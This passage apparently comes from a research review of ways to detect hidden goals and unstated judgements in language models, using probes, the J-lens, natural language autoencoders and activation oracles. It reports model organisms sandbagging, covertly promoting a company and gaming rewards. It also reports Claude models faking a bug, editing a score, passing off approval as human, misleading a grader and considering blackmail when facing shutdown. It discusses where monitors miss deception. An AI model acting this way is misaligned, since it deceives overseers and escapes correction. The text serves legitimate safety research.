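The maths organism was the hardest for both. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it doesn't believe it has the goal at that point in the conversation, perhaps because it writes "I am trained to" underperform in its reasoning, while the other organisms state their behaviour directly. When they put an example of the model's own deliberate underperformance earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the earlier answer also contains a mistake that contradicts the model's denial. That makes the lie partly contextual, and these probes learned from contextual lies.

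The Bird Labs organism allowed a sharper test because one line of its system prompt specifies whether the user is an enterprise customer or on the free tier. When asked about graphics processors, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users in 158 of 159 cases and never to free users. It denied having the goal in both tiers. The probe distinguished these denials from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 99.7% for the enterprise tier and 75% for the free tier.

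The lower figure may not be a failure, because if the free-tier persona has no such goal, its denial is true and a perfect detector would score 50%. The contrast also suggests that the probe isn't just recognising the topic, which was a concern because an organism's lies all concern one topic and its honest denials concern others. Here the topic and the weights stay the same, yet most of the signal disappears. The remaining 25 points above chance could come from the topic or from a trace of the goal. At the strict threshold, the probe flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials, no more than its false-alarm rate, so an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have passed it.

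### Why the two studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.65 for their better probe, while Hollinsworth and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.9 on most of the organisms. Both teams trained a separate probe on each organism's own activations and kept only lies whose written reasoning revealed the hidden behaviour, so neither choice explains the difference.

Much of the difference comes from the metric. The axial probe's median recall of 40% at a 2% false-positive rate is a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, which is close to 0.65. The comparison is rough because Hollinsworth and colleagues set their threshold on each organism's own honest answers, whereas Cooney and colleagues had to set theirs in advance on ordinary responses. But in both studies, a probe with a strict threshold misses most lies of this kind.

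The axial probe still does better when both probes are scored by AUROC. In a comparison that left the written reasoning in place and added no follow-up question, its median over the seven shared organisms was 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Linear probes trained on FIBS at single layers had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 in the deeper layers, so the axial design accounts for at least 0.09 of the 0.19 gap. The rest could come from the training data, since the Did-You-Lie probe was trained on lies about which country a city is in, or from differences in the questions and in the honest answers used for comparison. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate these effects.

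The design mattered much less once they added the follow-up question and removed the reasoning. All four designs then had medians between 0.89 and 0.91. This would make sense if, as suggested earlier, the question leads the model to do the combining that a wider probe would otherwise do.

### Lie detectors that guide training

Developers could also use a lie detector to decide which responses a model learns from, but optimising a model against a detector can weaken the detector. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* studies a method that uses the detector only when labelling the training data.

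In preference learning, reviewers choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. In this method, a cheap, easily fooled reviewer judges most responses, while a linear probe flags suspicious ones for a careful, expensive reviewer. In the study, which simulated both reviewers, a lie beat a truthful answer about 73% of the time if the probe missed it and 12% if the probe flagged it.

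The probe's sensitivity largely determined whether the models learned to deceive or to be honest. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that in an earlier experiment with Llama models, low recall produced deceptive models and high recall pushed them towards honesty. The larger study found the same pattern in Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. When the probe caught at least 90% of lies, deception fell substantially at every model size. With less sensitive probes, the reward models were more likely to score undetected lies above honest answers.

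Larger models also ended up more honest. With a probe set to catch 99% of lies, the share of responses that were both deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for the one with 405 billion. The trend held only when the probe was set to catch at least 80% of lies, and the largest model was trained only once. The larger models were already more honest before the final stage of training, so better detection doesn't fully explain the trend.

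When the researchers trained the probe on a different dataset, it wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful responses by Qwen models at 90% recall. They also tried a version that rejects every flagged response without sending it to the careful reviewer. At high recall, this version left 10 to 20% of responses deceptive and undetected, about the same as the full method. It still performed well when the probe flagged about half of the truthful responses.

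All the lies in the study contradicted something in the prompt, so the study doesn't show whether the method would work for hidden beliefs. If scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a rough calculation suggests that a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 would catch about 44% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate. That is close to the 40% that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured for hidden goals. To catch 90% of lies, the probe would have to flag about 27% of honest answers.

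## Reading plans and judgements the model does not state

A model can conclude that a scenario is a test, or look for a way around its instructions, without saying anything false, so a lie detector would have no false statement to detect. Researchers also can't train an ordinary probe for a judgement they haven't thought of, because they can't label examples of it. In these cases, they need a way to identify what is in the stream without knowing in advance what to look for.

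A monitor can sometimes read a model's plan before it appears in the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the plan influenced the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

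### What the J-lens showed in audits

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's safety tests and to two model organisms. The table lists what they read in each case and how they checked it.

| Case | Position | Words in the J-lens | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 has a chance to blackmail an executive | Last position before the reply | "leverage", "threatening", "murder" | None for these words |
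| Same test | Early in the prompt | "fake", "fictional" | Removing these and similar directions |
| Opus 4.5 receives false search results | Inside the results | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | None |
| Opus 4.6 invents a software bug | Comma where it changes course, then the verb "add" | "panic", then "fake" | None |
| Opus 4.6 edits a performance score | Part of a field name | "manipulation" | None |
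| Opus 4.6 replaces a tool's wrong answer | Start of the tool call, then just after the wrong answer | "hiding", then "secret" | None |
| Opus 4.6 has a subagent approve its action | Message that passes the approval off as human | "fake", "fraud" | None |
| Organism that games coding tasks | "I" at the start of the reply | "fake", "secretly", "trick" | Comparison with a clean model |
| Organism that exploits reward models | Start of the reply | "reward", "bias" | Comparison with a clean model |

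In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. "Leverage" and "scandal" appear in the lens as the model reads about the affair, and "survival" and "shutdown" appear as it reads about the plan. But the unmodified model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The words show what the model had noticed and perhaps considered, but a monitor that treated them as a plan to blackmail would have raised a false alarm.

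In the search test, another AI agent told Opus 4.5 to look up anything it liked, then returned fabricated results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. A text monitor could notice the omission, and the J-lens readings suggest that Opus left the results out because it took them for a prompt injection (an attack hidden in text the model reads). Nobody removed the directions behind those readings to see whether Opus would then have reported the results.

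The four Opus 4.6 cases are also selected examples. In the first, the model failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared before the model had written any word about deception, which is the kind of early warning a monitor needs. But with ten words per token at each of 25 layers, a 1,000-token transcript produces 250,000 words to search, and some will look incriminating by chance. "Fake" may also be common in honest programming, where people make up data for tests. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong answer, and the researchers trace it to a system prompt that described tool calls as private.

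### Removing the suspicion of a test

Only the blackmail case includes an intervention. The researchers chose 28 tokens that suggest an artificial situation, such as "fictional", "benchmark" and "simulation", and removed their J-lens directions from the middle layers at every position. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal.

Removing these directions cut the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180. If the removal had no effect and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the altered runs only about once in 10,000 times. So the model's suspicion was one reason for its good behaviour, and the directions represented at least part of that suspicion. The model also had other reasons, since it still refused in most of the altered runs, usually on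 ethical grounds.

The researchers compared the altered model with the intact one, not with one that had lost 28 unrelated directions, so general disruption could explain some of the effect. A separate experiment makes this less likely. The researchers found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active on hoax science papers and on the blackmail prompt. When they suppressed that one feature, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50.

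### Reactions to ordinary requests

The lens also shows judgements when the model is behaving properly. In two versions of one prompt, a user mentions taking 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller, and says that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the lens showed "safe" for the standard dose and "dangerous" for the overdose. In the base model, it showed "pain" and "now" for both doses.

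In another experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They had already measured its preferences, so they wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it had rejected. Right after "Option A" or "Option B", the lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than when the reply began with the preferred option or a factual error. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option, so its text contained no objection for a monitor to find.

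### Models with implanted aims

The first organism had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a task instead of doing the task. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared a clean model with the organism at three stages of training, using 40 ordinary coding prompts, such as one for a program that checks credit card numbers. They made each reply begin with "I" and counted words related to deception in the lens at that token. They found many such words at all three stages of the organism's training and essentially none in the clean model.

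The words were already common at the first stage, when the model had been trained only on invented documents about reward hacks. They may therefore reflect the content of those documents as much as the model's plans. They became more common after training on coding tasks taught the model to hack, and less common after safety training partly corrected it. The signal was weaker at other positions and absent on prompts that didn't involve code, where this model behaves well.

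The second organism believes that reward models, which score answers during training, have a fixed set of biases. It exploits these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and hides this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a clean model, or for the organism when the older logit lens was used.

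In both experiments, the researchers knew what they had implanted and counted words they had chosen to match it. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" in a list that mostly contains words like "assistant" and "chat".

### Turning a vector into sentences

A list of words doesn't show how the ideas relate, and several methods therefore produce sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single stream vector in place of a token embedding and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to reproduce the vector. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, because a good description is one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. The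 score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Here h is the original vector, ĥ is the reconstruction and m is the average vector. A reconstructor that always returned m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The verbalizer would write nonsense if training began from plain copies, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for small reconstruction errors while the reconstructor learned from the verbalizer's output. This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

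A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) doesn't guarantee that a description includes what a monitor needs. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5, so a description could leave out everything in the J-space and still score well.

The two parts could also develop a private code in which words don't have their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

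### Checking the descriptions

The best evidence for the method comes from a finding that the researchers could check outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, a user wrote about drinking vodka alone at night and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

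The researchers also use descriptions to intervene on the model. They edit the text, reconstruct vectors from the old and new versions, and add the difference to the stream. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" this way, Opus 4.6 followed the new plan about half the time.

The researchers used the same technique to study unspoken reasoning about grading. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had broken a rule against using macros and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader. That is a single example, but the researchers tested a simpler version in Opus 4.6. A system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added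 the resulting difference vector at one token. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear when they used Anthropic's public interface.

The descriptions also contain false details. For the rabbit couplet, one quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The reconstruction test removes only some of these errors, because a false detail on the right theme can still help reproduce the vector. When the researchers deleted single claims, reconstruction suffered most from the loss of true claims, then false but related ones, then unrelated ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

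These checks cover claims about the text, which anyone can look up. No similar check exists for a claim such as "the model suspects a test", and a verbalizer that has learned what such transcripts usually contain could produce a plausible thought that isn't in the vector.

### How often models suspect a test

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated. They described 50 random tokens from each response and counted a transcript as suspicious if any description referred to an evaluation. This method flagged 16% of tests for destructive coding, where the model never voiced a suspicion, and 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. It flagged less than 1% of real conversations.

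Because any one of 50 tokens is enough to flag a transcript, false alarms can add up, as they do for a probe that takes the highest score in a prompt. The low figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms are rare, at least on that kind of text. The method can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, the model openly said it was being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged, probably because the 50 tokens often didn't come from the relevant passage.

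Since nobody can observe the model's belief directly, the researchers checked the measure by changing things that should affect that belief. The measure went up when they steered the model towards suspicion and down when they steered it away. Rewriting test questions to resemble real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 sets of tests. It therefore works as a relative measure, but a score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance that it is being tested.

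Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a version that needs less compute from the J-lens, using the scores for "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. It responded to the same changes in the expected direction. It also separated positions that the longer descriptions had flagged from a sample of the rest, with an AUROC of 0.853. But the descriptions had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. If the scores for flagged and unflagged positions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 20% of the flagged positions, and only about 4% of its alarms would be at flagged positions.

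### Asking the stream a question

An activation oracle is a copy of the model, fine-tuned to answer questions about stream vectors that researchers insert into its first layers, so an auditor can use it to ask about a specific property. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses one to ask whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed. The paper compares the scores for the two answers, then repeats the question with the options reversed in case the scores are biased towards the option listed last.

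*Activation Oracles* reports that its oracles achieved the best results on three of four auditing tasks in early tests, although they had never trained on vectors from the fine-tuned models they were auditing. Results improved with both the amount and the variety of training data.

Accuracy depends heavily on the layer the vectors come from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested oracles on models trained to keep a secret word. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle named the word 41% of the time from vectors three-quarters of the way up the model, but only 6% of the time from vectors halfway up. An oracle without the vectors could be right at most 5% of the time, so the oracle did get information about the word from the later layer, but an auditor who chose the middle layer would have learned almost nothing.

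An oracle's answers can also come from sources other than the vectors it is given. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested an oracle on vectors from written reasoning in which a model had changed its answer to please a user without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from honest reasoning. When asked why a model had gone back on a step, it mostly repeated nearby keywords. On topics censored in China, its answers came mainly from its own training rather than from the model it was reading.

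A question makes it easier for an oracle to invent an answer, because it suggests what a plausible one would look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. For this reason, the researchers put more weight on an unprompted description than on an answer to a leading question.

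Newer designs are meant to limit such answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* trains oracles on text the model itself wrote, and on questions that an oracle can't answer just by reconstructing the text behind the vector. It reports modest reductions in invention and vagueness. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), from the research group Transluce, reduces the vector to a short list of concepts, and a second model must answer from that list alone. An auditor can then check which concepts an answer could have come from. The concepts became easier to interpret with more training data.

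Building an oracle from a copy of the suspect model can also make the oracle less effective. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes experiments by Fornasiere and colleagues in which oracles did significantly worse without a safe base model to start from. The experiments tested a worst case, in which the model organisms fully expressed their unwanted behaviour. Developers may be able to use a checkpoint saved before the behaviour developed, but the experiments do not establish whether an oracle built that way can still read the final model.

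### Giving the tools to an auditing agent

Anthropic tested whether its descriptions help an AI agent find the hidden aim of the organism that exploits reward models. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the organism but could not see its training data, and had to work out that one motive lay behind the organism's many odd habits. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

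The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The improvement also depended on the layer, since descriptions from two-thirds of the way up the model mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connects them. When the agent could search the organism's pretraining data, it found the answer quickly and the descriptions added nothing. The verbalizer in this test was a copy of the organism and had learned the same invented research on reward models, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights and not from the vector.

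The J-lens takes much less compute than full descriptions and gave an agent similar help on most of the transcripts tested. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the agent to judge 18 claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts. On four of them, it did about as well with the J-lens as with full descriptions. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10 with the J-lens, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 with the descriptions. The correct answers came from the earlier study of the descriptions, which gave the descriptions an advantage.

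Other results are mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a study in which methods that read a model's internals gave an auditing agent no advantage (Sheshadri et al., 2026), and others in which probes detected reward hacking in coding tasks (including Bergen et al., 2026). Detecting reward hacking is a narrower task than auditing, because a researcher can often confirm a hack from the code and use it as a labelled example, whereas an auditing agent must first work out what to look for.

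Compute also limits how these methods can be used. The J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, so it could screen large numbers of transcripts. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each vector, or 5 million to cover every token of a 10,000-token transcript, which restricts it to selected passages.

### Behaviour too practised to appear

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that watching the J-space could miss a bad behaviour that has become so well practised that it runs without using the J-space at all. Their ablation results make this plausible, since the model could still classify sentiment and pick the odd one out with the J-space ablated. Both tasks require judgements much like those a monitor might want to read.

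Whether a concept appears in the lens also depends on how the model has to use it. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the model had to predict that word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When it had to name the word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. In a variant of the line-length experiment, the model had to give only the first letter of the character count. Numbers still appeared in the lens throughout the passage, although the answer was "F", and replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to "S".

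Conversely, a word that appears in the lens may play no part in what the model does next. In the experiment that exchanged "Spanish" for "French", "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, including tasks the exchange hardly affected, such as continuing the text or spotting a sentence in another language.

The reward-hacking organism is the closest thing to a test on bad behaviour. Training it to hack made words about deception more common in its J-space, which is mildly reassuring. But the researchers did not remove the directions for those words to see whether the hacking would continue, or train the behaviour for longer to see whether the words would eventually disappear.

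Researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. On progress reports written after an agent had faked a software bug, training lowered the model's dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words such as "honestly" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore depended on directions that the lens can read.

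A second test, in which the model played professional roles with secret instructions to deceive, gave a weaker result. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 such directions raised it only to 0.23. Removing them from the untrained model also raised its score, from 0.38 to 0.48. With the directions removed from both models, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower, compared with 0.33 lower before removal. More than half of the improvement therefore remained, which means that much of what the model had learned either used directions outside the researchers' list or did not pass through the J-space.
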